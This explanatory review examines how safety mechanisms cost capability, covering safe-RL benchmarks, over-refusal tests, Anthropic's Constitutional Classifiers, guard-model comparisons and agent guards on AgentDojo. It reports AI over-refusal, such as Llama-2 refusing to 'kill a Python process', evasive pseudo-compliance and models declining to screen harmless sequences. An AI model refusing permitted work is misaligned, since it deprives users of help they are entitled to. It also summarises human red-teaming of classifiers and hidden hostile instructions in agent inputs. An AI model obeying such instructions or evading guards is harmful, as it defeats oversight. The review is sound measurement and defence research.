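*OmniSafe* (2023) describes a software toolkit for running such experiments. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) connected the toolkit to nine industrial planning problems in areas such as energy and supply chains. The thesis *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics* describes another suite, safe-control-gym, which is closer to runtime filters because it covers classical control methods as well as reinforcement learning. Researchers can also use it to disturb a robot's inputs or change its physical properties, which tests whether a method stays safe when its model of the robot is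 wrong.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran the simulation on graphics processors and reached 25 to 180 times the peak speed of Safety-Gymnasium. This let them train seven safe learning methods and plain PPO on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten runs of each. No method was best in every setting. They tested no runtime filters, but their detailed results show how much the scoring rule matters.

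### Rare disasters and the average

A limit on average safety cost permits rare disasters. Suppose one robot brushes against an obstacle for 24 steps in every episode. Another gets stuck in a danger zone for all 1,000 steps in 2.4% of episodes and is perfectly safe in the rest. Both have an average safety cost of 24, so both comply with a limit of 25. Oh and colleagues, whose filters aim for a failure probability of exactly zero, make the same objection to the constrained process.

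Researchers can choose a constraint that is sensitive to rare, bad episodes. Ray and colleagues mention limiting the probability of a high total, or limiting the average over a chosen share of the worst episodes. In the worst 5% of episodes, the first robot still averages 24, while the second averages 480.

The average also holds only for the conditions tested. Wu and colleagues point out that a robot that stays within its limit against the opponents it trained with may exceed that limit against a new one.

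Averaging over tasks can also hide violations. Ji and colleagues report that all the safe methods kept their average safety cost within the limit on the speed tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian's mean safety cost over the six tasks was 0.98 times the limit, but on the humanoid task alone it was 2.38 times the limit.

### What happens when the tail is removed

A plot of the whole distribution should reveal rare disasters. OmniSafe's *Case Study* plots this distribution for several methods, each trained on four tasks for 10 million steps with five random seeds. It compares how often each method exceeded the limit during training and how large its worst violations were. The extremes were larger with PPO-Lagrangian than with a variant that adjusts the penalty more smoothly. But before plotting, OmniSafe's developers removed data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, and they don't say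 how many.

This can remove the events that a safety comparison should find. Suppose a robot has a safety cost of 10 in 995 episodes and 1,000 in the other five. The mean is about 15 and the standard deviation about 70, so the cut-off is near 224. Removing the five episodes above it lowers both the mean and the maximum safety cost to 10.

Worse disasters would still be removed, because they also raise the standard deviation. If a fraction p of episodes are equally disastrous and the rest are normal, each disaster lies √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean. This exceeds three when p is below 10%. A robot with a disaster in 9% of episodes would therefore look perfectly safe, while the plot for a robot with one in 11% would include them all.

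Real safety costs vary more smoothly, so the effect on the published plots may be small, and it could change the comparison in either direction. If the developers calculated the cut-off separately for each method, an erratic method would have a higher cut-off and keep more of its bad episodes than a method that is usually steady but occasionally fails. Removing outlying returns can make a plot easier to read, but for safety costs it would be better to keep every point and use a logarithmic axis.

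### Three agents and two limits

When a benchmark uses a pass/fail limit, the ranking depends on where the limit is set. The table ranks three imaginary robots by return and places any robot over the limit last.

| Robot | Return | Average safety cost | Rank at a limit of 25 | Rank at a limit of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90 | 30 | 3 | 1 |
| Steady | 70 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

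With a cost limit of 25, the parked robot ranks above the fast one, although it does no work. If it had stayed parked throughout training, its cost rate would be zero, so under the rule of Ray and colleagues, a working robot could beat it outright only if it also incurred no cost during training.

The returns of the fast and steady robots aren't directly comparable either, because the fast one does 50% more harm. To find out which training method is better, researchers would have to retrain both robots at several harm limits and compare their trade-off curves.

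Several CRAX results have the same problems. For each task, Tomilin and colleagues count as the winner the method with the highest return among those with an average safety cost below 25. The table shows three cases.

| Task | Method | Return | Average safety cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals, level 1 | FOCOPS | 37.2 | 25.1 | Over the limit |
| Reach goals, level 1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3 | 24.9 | Win |
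| Walk with feet lifted, level 3 | PPO | 15.6 | 135.9 | Over the limit |
| Walk with feet lifted, level 3 | P3O | 0.1 | 1.4 | Win |
| Walk under a low ceiling, level 1 | PPO | 5,230 | 20.2 | Win |
| Walk under a low ceiling, level 1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 2,793 | 6.4 | Within the limit |

In the goal task, a difference of 0.2 in safety cost decided the winner, although FOCOPS, another constrained method, had an 8% higher return. In the second task, a six-legged robot must walk without using four of its feet. P3O, whose penalty grows while violations continue, won with almost no return. This was one of only three wins for P3O at the hardest level, where it tied with FOCOPS for first place.

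The ceiling task is the most informative about capability cost. PPO met the constraint without taking it into account, so meeting it didn't require any loss of return. But PPO-Lagrangian's return was 47% lower. That whole difference is excess cost, in the sense used for the warehouse robot, and it comes from the training method.

If the pass mark were 26 instead of 25, with no retraining, CRPO would have two wins at the hardest level instead of none, and FOCOPS would have one instead of three. CRPO alternates between raising return and reducing harm, and it ended just over the limit on the two tasks it would win. Tomilin and colleagues did retrain PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15 and 35. Its return fell much more at 15 than it rose at 35. They didn't retrain the other methods at those limits, so we don't know how the methods would rank there.

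A limit of 25 is also stricter in some tasks than in others. Ray and colleagues left the limit to the designer, but later benchmarks kept their value of 25. In CRAX, an episode lasts 200 steps in the arm-reaching task and 2,000 in the box-pushing task, so the permitted safety cost per step is ten times as high in the arm-reaching task.

### Violations during training

Final scores leave out the harm done while a robot was learning. This doesn't matter if all the training happens in simulation, but it matters a great deal on real hardware. Ray and colleagues therefore include the cost rate in their ranking. Even a point robot that averages a cost of 25 per episode throughout its 10 million training steps does something unsafe in 250,000 of them. They acknowledge that a method that swings between very safe and very unsafe can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

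Tomilin and colleagues measured how far each of four methods exceeded the limit during training. On the humanoid speed task at the easiest level, all four finished within the limit, but three had exceeded it earlier in training. P3O's average overshoot on that task was larger than the limit itself. P3O also learned fastest on average across the eight tasks, so a table of final results would show its speed but not how far it exceeded the limit during training.

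### Settings that have nothing to do with safety

A method's return can depend more on ordinary tuning than on how it handles safety. PPO and its variants use a setting to limit how far each update can move the policy. On the easiest box-pushing task, Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1, which raised the returns of three constrained methods from 25–34 to about 81, while their safety costs stayed close to 25. FOCOPS, which doesn't use this setting, scored about 50 in the same experiment. FOCOPS had won this task in the main comparison, where the setting was 0.3.

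Implementations of the same algorithm can also produce different results. Ji and colleagues compared three implementations of CPO on the humanoid speed task. All three stayed within the limit, but their own earned 71% of PPO's return, while the other two earned 36% and 5%. With gaps this large, a rival method's low return may be due more to its code or settings than to the safety constraint.

### Choosing a runtime filter

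Researchers who test a runtime filter on these benchmarks often compare it with methods that have a different safety target. A filter usually tries to prevent every violation, which corresponds to d = 0, while a constrained method trained with d = 25 may use unsafe shortcuts for 25 steps per episode. If the filter earns less reward, the stricter target may explain the gap. Equal reward is a stronger result for the filter than it appears, because the filter was held to the stricter target.

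*ProSh* (2025) compares a shielded agent with five constrained methods on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks. *ProSh* acknowledges that the methods aren't always directly comparable. Some of the constrained methods pursue high returns, while PPO-Sauté was in most cases the only method safe during training. The five methods also ran with OmniSafe's standard settings, which may not suit every task.

Zhang and colleagues tested their learned filter on a task in which a car earns reward for driving in a circle but must stay inside a boundary. They measured the share of episodes without any violation, a stricter test than an average. Their car had no violations and an average return of 19.20, while every rival method had some violations. When they trained the policy without the filter in the loop, the return fell to 8.96 and 1.6% of episodes had a violation. Training a new policy through the finished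 filter gave a return of 18.46, again without violations. A buyer who can't retrain a controller should therefore not expect a return of 19.20.

A benchmark's design can also affect how well a filter performs. Ray and colleagues warn that methods that move an action to the nearest safe one are sensitive to how the benchmark scales the robot's controls. Safety-Gymnasium gives no model of the robot's motion, so Oh and colleagues had to learn their filters from simulation. An engineer with a good model of a real robot might build a better filter than these tests suggest.

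Most of the benchmark results compare whole training methods, but someone adding a filter to an existing robot needs to compare the same policy with and without it. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison outside the standard benchmarks, on the task in which their humanoid walks near protected regions. They trained one policy without safety terms, then added a barrier-function filter at four gains and ran each setting 4,096 times.

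| Filter on the same walking policy | Runs without a violation | Return | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 | – |
| Gain 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 | 2% |
| Gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 3% |
| Gain 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 10% |
| Gain 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 14% |

Lowering the gain from 1 to 0.1 prevented about ten more violations in 4,096 runs and reduced the return by another 7% of its unfiltered value. Lowering it to 0 reduced the return again without improving the measured safety. The policy that Zhang and colleagues trained through their own filter also reached 99.95% safety, with a return of 2,365, 8% more than the barrier-function filter achieved at that level. That advantage includes the benefit of retraining, since the barrier-function filter was applied to a policy trained without it.

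## How is the cost of refusals and guard models measured in language models?

Users mostly notice that a guard has made a chatbot less capable when the chatbot refuses a harmless request. The measured rate of these refusals depends heavily on which requests researchers test, and those requests usually come from one of three sources.

| Test | Source of the requests | Whose experience the refusal rate describes |
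|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal set, such as XSTest, OR-Bench or FalseReject | Prompts written to look dangerous but be harmless | Someone whose wording happens to sound alarming |
| Capability benchmark, such as MMLU or GPQA | Exam questions | Someone who works on those subjects at that level |
| Traffic sample | Conversations with a chatbot in everyday use | The average user |

### Prompts that only look dangerous

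XSTest, from 2023, contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Llama-2, also from 2023, replied that it could not help to harm any living being, "including a Python process". OR-Bench tests for the same kind of mistaken refusal with about 80,000 borderline prompts, and FalseReject is a later collection of the same type.

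*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models on XSTest and OR-Bench. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

| Model | Refusals on XSTest | Refusals on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.78% | 10.38% |
| Teuken-7B | 11.11% | 4.62% |
| Airavata-7B | 1.56% | 40.70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.67% | 0.26% |
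| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.00% | 0.32% |

The two largest models in the table almost never refused a harmless prompt. Among the others, the ranking depends on the test set. Airavata refused far fewer harmless prompts than Llama-2 on XSTest but far more on OR-Bench. The reported XSTest rates may be too low. XSTest has 450 prompts, of which only 250 are safe, yet every XSTest rate in the study is a multiple of 1/450. If the researchers counted refusals of safe prompts and divided by all 450, the true rates are 1.8 times as high, and Llama-2-7B refused 17.6% of the safe prompts.

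The audit also measured how often each model complied with harmful prompts, and found almost no correlation with over-refusal (r = −0.03). Airavata refused more of OR-Bench's harmless prompts than any other model, yet complied with 11.70% of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of the harmless prompts and complied with 0.16% of the harmful ones. These results show that a model can refuse often without being safe. They don't show that any one model could become safer without refusing more, because the audit compared different models, not different settings of one model.

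A refusal rate on such a set is not the rate that users meet. The overall rate is a weighted average,

overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

where each w is the share of traffic made up of one kind of request, and r is the refusal rate for that kind. Suppose a system refuses 10% of XSTest-like prompts, and one request in 500 is of that kind. Those refusals then add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate. The writers of over-refusal sets choose prompts that are likely to trip a system up, which makes the sets good at exposing a weakness and poor at estimating how many people it affects. The *PGuard* guards, for example, blocked a larger share of prompts on over-refusal sets than of requests in benign text traffic.

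These sets also measure the whole system, not just the guard. The models in the audit ran without a separate guard, so all their refusals came from training.

### Why capability benchmarks can miss over-refusal

Most questions in a capability benchmark don't look dangerous, so a system can refuse far too much and still score well. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on two versions of the same safety examples. In one version, each answer began with a stock refusal and then explained it. In the other, each answer contained only the explanation. The model trained with stock refusals answered 40% of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, and the other model answered 65%.

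The model that refused far more averaged 54.08 on six capability benchmarks, and the other averaged 53.25. The experiment tested safety training, but the benchmarks would be just as insensitive to a guard that made the same mistakes.

Capability benchmarks are more useful for measuring a guard's effect when researchers report each subject separately, as in the June test of Fable 5. If a guard blocks a quarter of the questions in a subject, and the model would have answered 80% of the blocked questions correctly, the score in that subject falls by 20 points. In an average across dozens of subjects, the same loss can be too small to notice.

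### The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used all three kinds of test on one family of guards. Each guard has one classifier that checks the user's request and another that scores the chatbot's answer as it appears, token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted topics, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals.

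The study describes three versions of the guard, with different evidence for each.

| Version | Forbidden content | Evidence of protection | Refusals on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | More than 3,000 hours of attempts by people to get around it | About 44% of traffic |
| Improved version | The same | A sample of the prompts from those attempts | About 1.74% of traffic |
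| Chemical-weapons version | Chemical weapons only | Automated tests | 0.38 percentage points more than without the guard |

The best-known evidence of protection comes from thousands of hours of human testing on a prototype that refused almost half of ordinary traffic, but the best-known cost figure comes from the chemical-weapons version, which those testers never attacked. Quoting the two together therefore combines the protection of one system with the cost of another.

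The 0.38-point increase comes from 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. The 23.7% of extra computation is also for this version. Anthropic chose the guard's thresholds to catch the largest share of attacks while limiting refusals. One limit allowed refusals on OR-Bench to rise by at most 5 points, so a good OR-Bench result for this guard would partly reflect this tuning.

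Results for chemistry were much worse than the average suggests. The guard wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. Suppose that 1% of traffic consists of questions like those in GPQA and that the guard never blocks anything else. The overall refusal rate is then

0.01 × 26.05% ≈ 0.26%

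This is lower than the 0.38 points measured on real traffic, but the guard would still block one in four questions from a chemist who asked only questions like these. Because the overall increase was 0.38 points, questions that the guard blocks this often can make up at most about 1.5% of traffic, though these could still come from a large number of scientists.

Sharma and colleagues also took 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat. The model itself refused 3.6% of them, and the guard blocked another 3.4%. The guard therefore blocked ordinary chemistry questions at about nine times the average rate, though far below the GPQA rate. This test avoids a common error by counting only the blocks that the guard added. A guard's false positive rate, measured on its own, overstates how much capability the guard removes if the model would have refused some of those requests anyway.

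The researchers attribute the errors on difficult chemistry to the classifiers' limited abilities, because larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors when robustness was held at 20%. The trend may be weaker at the much higher robustness that a finished guard needs.

### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues describe a cheaper design with two stages. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to numbers that the chatbot computes anyway while writing, scores every exchange. If the score is high, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and a weighted combination of the two scores decides whether to block it. The average cost of checking an exchange is

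c₁ + p · c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and p is the share of exchanges that reach the second. An earlier version used a small language model as its first stage. That model cost a third as much as the second stage and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the average cost was 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units. The probe costs almost nothing and passes on 5.5%, which gives about 0.055 × 3 = 0.165 units. This agrees with the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report between the two versions.

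They also report a 40-fold saving, but the baseline is a single large classifier that they built as an intermediate step and ran on all traffic, not the guard from 2025. Their summary of four systems shows the difference.

| System | Computation (older design = 100) | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Their own version of the older design | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single large classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
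| Two language-model stages | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving relative to the older design is about 29-fold, but not all of it comes from the new architecture. An updated second-stage classifier alone cut the cost to a third.

In their text, Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their table gives the older design a rate of only 0.073%. They don't explain the gap, but the figures come from different systems. The 0.38 points come from the chemical-weapons guard of Sharma and colleagues, whose thresholds allowed up to 0.5 points of extra refusals on longer WildChat conversations and a 5% false positive rate on single requests. The 0.073% comes from a new version of that design with different underlying models and broader rules, which was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat and measured during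 its first week in use. The different thresholds probably explain much of the gap.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports an 87% drop in refusals, which is the fall from 0.38% to 0.05%. With 0.073% as the baseline, the drop is 32%. The two intermediate systems in the table refused even less than the final one.

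Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper's figure includes every query the system flagged, even harmful ones. Wrongful refusals therefore made up at most 0.05% of the traffic. The summary also gives the extra computation as about 1%. That figure is for Claude Opus 4 traffic, while the refusal rate comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The same guard would add a larger percentage to the running costs of a cheaper model.

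Protection appears to have improved as well. Human testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older design, and one in 198,000 queries to the final system. But the later estimate rests on a single case, and Anthropic changed the target questions and rewards between the two campaigns.

Cunningham and colleagues set the older design and the single large classifier each to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public stand-in for real traffic. The table shows that on production traffic, one refused almost twice as many queries as the other. The researchers measured the two in different weeks, so the traffic may have differed. Even so, two guards with equal refusal rates on WildChat may not have equal rates in use.

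None of these averages describes specialists. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, but they don't say how much more often. The 0.05% figure also doesn't apply to later products such as Fable 5, which has much stricter guards. For Fable 5, Anthropic reports the share of sessions affected (fewer than 5%) rather than the share of requests. A guard that blocks 0.25% of requests at random would interrupt about 5% of sessions with 20 requests each.

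### Deciding what counts as a refusal

Researchers have to classify each answer as a refusal or not. With thousands of answers, they usually use another language model, called the judge, to do this. The choice of judge can change the result by more than the guard does.

Kim and Kim compared three automatic judges with people. Five graduate students read 550 answers that one model had given to harmless prompts, and marked each as compliance or refusal. The prompts came from XSTest and from OKTest, another set of harmless questions with alarming words. To measure agreement, the researchers used Cohen's kappa:

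κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. κ is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. If two raters each mark 80% of answers as compliant and agree on 90% of them, pₑ is 68% and κ is about 0.69.

| Judge | κ with people | Compliance on XSTest | Compliance on OKTest |
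|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, instructions for judging harmful prompts | 0.48 | 81% | 75% |
| WildGuard, a guard model | 0.60 | 79% | 68% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, instructions for judging harmless prompts | 0.81 | 71% | 60% |
| People | – | 74% | 58% |

The first and third rows used the same judge model, and all rows used the same answers. Changing only the judge's instructions raised the estimated refusal rate on OKTest from 25% to 40%, close to the 42% that people found. A developer who switched judges between two versions of a product could easily mistake a difference of this size for an effect of the guard. However, the study did not measure how often two people would agree, because each student read different answers.

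Most of the disagreement comes from answers that are neither clear refusals nor full answers. Asked how to shoot a goal in football, one model replied that it had no physical abilities and could not do so, then offered some tips on technique. A lenient judge counts this answer as compliance because it includes tips. Kim and Kim call such answers pseudo-compliance. They count an answer as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the main thing the user asked for or replaces it with warnings.

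Suppose that 70 of 100 answers are complete, 15 are evasive and 15 are plain refusals. The refusal rate is 15% or 30%, depending on whether the judge counts evasive answers as refusals. If an evasive answer is worth half a complete one, the loss in usefulness is 22.5%. A graded score like this fits the definition of capability cost better than a yes-or-no label, but it requires a defensible value for partial answers. Guards can also produce partial answers. For example, the output classifier of Sharma and colleagues can stop an answer midway, and the part already shown may be useful or worthless.

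Judge models seem to agree more about refusals than about harm. Al Hasan and Biswas had two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, label the same answers. The judges agreed closely on over-refusal (κ = 0.847), and the rates they gave each model were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.990). For harmful compliance, the correlation was only 0.356. One judge labeled Llama-3.1-8B as complying with 0.11% of harmful prompts, and the other with 1.12%. When a comparison matches guards on protection, the measure of protection may therefore be less reliable than the measure of over-refusal.

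High agreement between judges can also hide errors that they share. Both judges in the audit followed the same instructions, and both were among the models under test. One of the researchers checked 50 cases, described as disagreements between the judges, and sided with Llama in 47 and Qwen in 41. Those counts total 88, so the judges must have given the same verdict in at least 38 of the 50 cases. The check therefore provides less evidence about disputed answers than its description suggests.

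### When the guard itself refuses

A language model used as a guard can refuse to check an input. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) asked models to screen 844 protein sequences, of which 482 were stand-ins for toxins and 362 were harmless. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to assess 368 of the toxin stand-ins and 24 of the harmless sequences. Its apparent ability depends almost entirely on how those refusals are scored.

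| Treatment of refusals | Toxin stand-ins flagged | Harmless sequences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 28.1% of 114 | 1.5% of 338 |
| Counted as flags | 83.0% of 482 | 8.0% of 362 |
| Counted as passes | 6.6% of 482 | 1.4% of 362 |

Ali and colleagues report the first two treatments, and the last row follows from the same counts. Claude Sonnet 5's results changed even more. Counting refusals as flags, instead of leaving them out, raised its detection rate from 2.4% to 83.2% and its false positive rate from 0% to 37.6%.

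Leaving refusals out is the hardest treatment to defend, because the models refused the two kinds of sequence at very different rates. Opus 4.8 declined 76% of the toxin stand-ins and 7% of the harmless sequences, so the remaining sequences no longer represent the original test. How refusals should be counted depends on what the surrounding software does when the model gives no verdict. If the software halts the request, a refusal works as a block, and refusals of harmless sequences count as false positives. If it lets the request through, refusals of toxin stand-ins count as misses. Ali and colleagues add that counting refusals as flags doesn't show that the model examined the sequence, since it may just be avoiding the subject.

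Leaving out refusals similarly distorts tests of the protected chatbot, as Fable 5's two scores on medical exam questions showed. A later section covers the separate problem of how to score questions that are passed to a weaker model.

### Independent comparisons of guard models

Developers usually test their guards on data they chose themselves. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 28 guards from 17 providers under the same conditions. Some were specialised guard models, and others were general language models instructed to act as guards. The researchers built their own test data from handwritten, expert-selected and artificial examples, and paraphrased every artificial example so that a guard couldn't score well by recognising the style of the model that wrote it. The table gives some of the results for 1,300 samples.

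| Guard | Harmful samples caught | Harmless samples flagged | Delay | Price per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 s | $0.02 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s | $0.12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 s | $1.33 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict mode | 92.8% | 0.7% | 0.05 s | $0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.1% | 0.0% | 0.66 s | $0.55 |

A pass presumably means one run through all 1,300 samples. Qwen3Guard 8B, a specialised guard, matched GPT-5.2 on both kinds of error, took about a ninth of the time, and cost about an eleventh as much. Lakera Guard, also specialised, caught 93.9% of harmful samples at its default settings but flagged 14.0% of the harmless ones.

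Waibl and colleagues conclude that specialised guards are the better choice for moderating ordinary content. The general models caught more jailbreaks and raised fewer false alarms, but they cost 10 to 50 times as much and took 5 to 10 times as long. A company mainly concerned about determined attackers could therefore pick the wrong guard if it relied on the table alone.

The guards that score zero in the table may still block some harmless requests. Their confidence intervals in *BELLS-O* run from 0% to 1.3%, which fits a test with about 300 harmless samples. A guard that raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in real traffic, as Anthropic's did in 2025, would probably score at or near zero on this test, and so would one that raised them by 0.05 points.

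The result also depends heavily on which harmless samples are used. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guards, including a 4B model from the Qwen Guard family, on 79,331 texts. With its "controversial" verdicts counted as unsafe, the 4B model flagged about 46% of the safe texts. In *BELLS-O*, the family's 0.6B and 8B models flagged less than 1% of harmless samples in strict mode, so size is unlikely to explain the difference.

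The test data probably explains many of the guard's false positives. All the safe texts in the study by Harsh and colleagues come from a collection in which software had scored each text for toxicity from 0 to 1. The researchers called a text safe if its highest score was no more than 0.5. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 reduced the share of safe texts in the whole benchmark from 45.3% to 9.4%, so about four fifths of the "safe" texts had highest scores between 0.3 and 0.5. Many of the false positives may be borderline texts that the guard and the scoring software classified differently, rather than innocent requests that the guard misclassified.

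How "controversial" verdicts were counted also determined which guard ranked first. Harsh and colleagues ranked the guards by the share of unsafe texts they caught. Counting "controversial" as unsafe raised Qwen Guard's share from 46.75% to 83.97% and moved it from tenth place to first. The published figures imply that its false positive rate also rose, from about 7% to 46%. The ranking does not account for false positives, so a guard that flagged every text would come first. PoliteGuard came ninth, two places above Google's ShieldGemma, although it flagged a larger share of the safe texts (63%) than of the unsafe ones (59%).

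*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* avoids this problem by reporting the two kinds of error separately. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, ran the tests in partnership with NVIDIA, whose Nemotron guards are among those compared, and says it did the analysis independently. It used NVIDIA's documented prompts or settings for the Nemotron guards, and wrote its own safety policies for several rivals that take a user-supplied policy. Those rivals might have done better or worse with another policy. The policy used for ShieldGemma covered more kinds of harm than the four Google advertises.

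The main score in that comparison is the average F1 over three test sets. Each set counts for a third of the score, although XSTest provides only 6% of the 7,232 prompts and ToxicChat, which contains real user prompts from a chatbot demonstration, provides 70%. F1 also depends on how common harmful prompts are. A guard that catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of harmless ones would score about 0.92 on XSTest, where 44% of prompts are unsafe, and about 0.70 on ToxicChat, where roughly 7% are. Someone choosing a guard would therefore learn more from the separate error rates, because the average describes neither a typical user nor a specialist.

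### Delay and computation

A guard's running time is easy to measure, but it can be longer than the delay the guard adds for users. An operator can start the guard and the chatbot together and hold back the answer until the guard has finished. If the chatbot takes 0.8 seconds to produce its first word, a guard that needs 0.13 seconds adds no delay, while one that needs 1.12 seconds adds 0.32. If either guard ran before the chatbot instead, it would add its full running time.

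Wang and colleagues measured the delay a guard adds by timing the whole system with and without it. Artificial Analysis timed each guard separately, with one request at a time, which makes the guards easier to compare but can overstate the delay in a real product. It ran most of the guards on its own hardware but reached OpenAI's moderation service over the internet, so only that service's times include a network delay.

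The delay from checking the answer is harder to hide. A guard that needs the complete answer makes the user wait until the chatbot has finished writing. The output classifier of Sharma and colleagues avoids this by scoring each token as it appears, so users can start reading at once. But it has to score text before the rest of the answer is written, and it can't retract what the user has already read.

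The price of running a guard model depends on how fully its hardware is used. In *BELLS-O*, a pass with Qwen3Guard 8B cost $0.12 when it processed one sample at a time, which is 11 times cheaper than GPT-5.2, and about $0.015 in batches, which is 90 times cheaper. A company with steady traffic can fill the batches, but a small one may pay for a graphics processor that is idle most of the day.

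## What does a guard cost an agent that works through many steps?

An AI agent repeatedly calls a tool, such as a banking service or an email program, reads the result and chooses its next action until the task is finished. A guard may check the agent's actions, the material it reads or both, so the guard has many chances to make a mistake in a single task. Its error rate on single prompts is therefore a poor predictor of how many of the agent's tasks will fail.

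### How errors add up over a task

Suppose a guard wrongly blocks a harmless step with probability p, and its errors are independent. The share of n-step tasks that meet at least one false block is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1% error rate and 50 steps, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

| False blocks per step | 5 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 18.1% |

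Benchmark tasks are often much shorter than 50 steps. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted an average of 4.22 guard checks per task on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for agents. With a false-block rate of 1% per check, a guard would wrongly interrupt only about 4% of those tasks. The same guard could interrupt two in five 50-step tasks.

In practice, errors are rarely independent. A guard that mistakes one bank transfer for fraud will probably make the same mistake about the next. In the extreme case, it blocks every step in 1% of tasks and no steps in the rest. The error rate per step is still 1%, but now only 1% of tasks are affected. Most users are then unaffected, but the rest can't get past the guard by trying again. For example, Zheng and colleagues found that TS-Guard wrongly flagged 5.6% of safe examples, while its verdict was unstable on only 0.7%. Most of its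 false alarms would probably recur if the agent proposed the same action again.

A false block doesn't always end the task, because the agent may find another route. If it recovers from a share r of false blocks, the chance of losing the task falls to

1 − (1 − p(1 − r))ⁿ

With r at 80% and a 1% error rate, an agent loses 9.5% of 50-step tasks instead of 39.5%. But the detours take extra steps, which the guard also checks.

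*SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of recovery directly. Its mechanism can put an action on hold instead of forbidding it. For example, it can hold an email to a colleague until the agent has looked up the colleague's address in the contact list. Disabling this option lowered the agent's completion rate on ordinary AgentDojo tasks by 8.3 percentage points.

Developers can also set a guard's threshold to limit false alarms per task instead of per step. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) runs its guard on a set of safe tasks and records the highest risk score in each one. It then sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of those scores exceeds it. This method doesn't assume that errors are independent, but it works only if later tasks resemble the ones used for calibration. DreamGuard raised a false alarm in 3.7% of safe test runs on the benchmark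 used for calibration, and in 29.4% on AgentDojo with the same thresholds.

Delays accumulate too, even when the guard makes no mistakes. DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per check, or a little over a second for 50 steps. SafePred, a guard that uses a language model to predict the consequences of each action, took 7 to 19 seconds per check in the same study. Over 50 steps, that would add 6 to 16 minutes.

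### What AgentDojo measures

AgentDojo, released in 2024, gives an agent simulated tools and 97 user tasks in four settings: office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. Software checks whether the agent completed each task. For the security tests, the material that the agent reads also contains hostile instructions. Researchers report three measures:

- **Clean utility** is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking.
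- **Utility under attack** is the share it completes when hostile instructions are present.
- **Attack success** is the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wants.

Clean utility is the right measure of how much capability a mechanism removes in ordinary use, but utility under attack is also necessary because a mechanism can move the two in opposite directions. With the language model GPT-4o-mini as the agent, SecureGARD lowered clean utility from 67.4% to 58.8% and raised utility under attack from 37.3% to 61.6%. Reporting only utility under attack would show a gain of about 24 points and omit the loss of almost 9 points for users who never meet an attack.

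Clean utility alone can mislead as well. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, an agent guarded by TS-Guard completed 92.8% of benign AgentDojo tasks. In the test by Sun and colleagues, an agent with the same guard completed only 0.59% under attack. The agents and test conditions differed, but a guard that abandons the task as soon as it detects a possible problem would produce this pattern.

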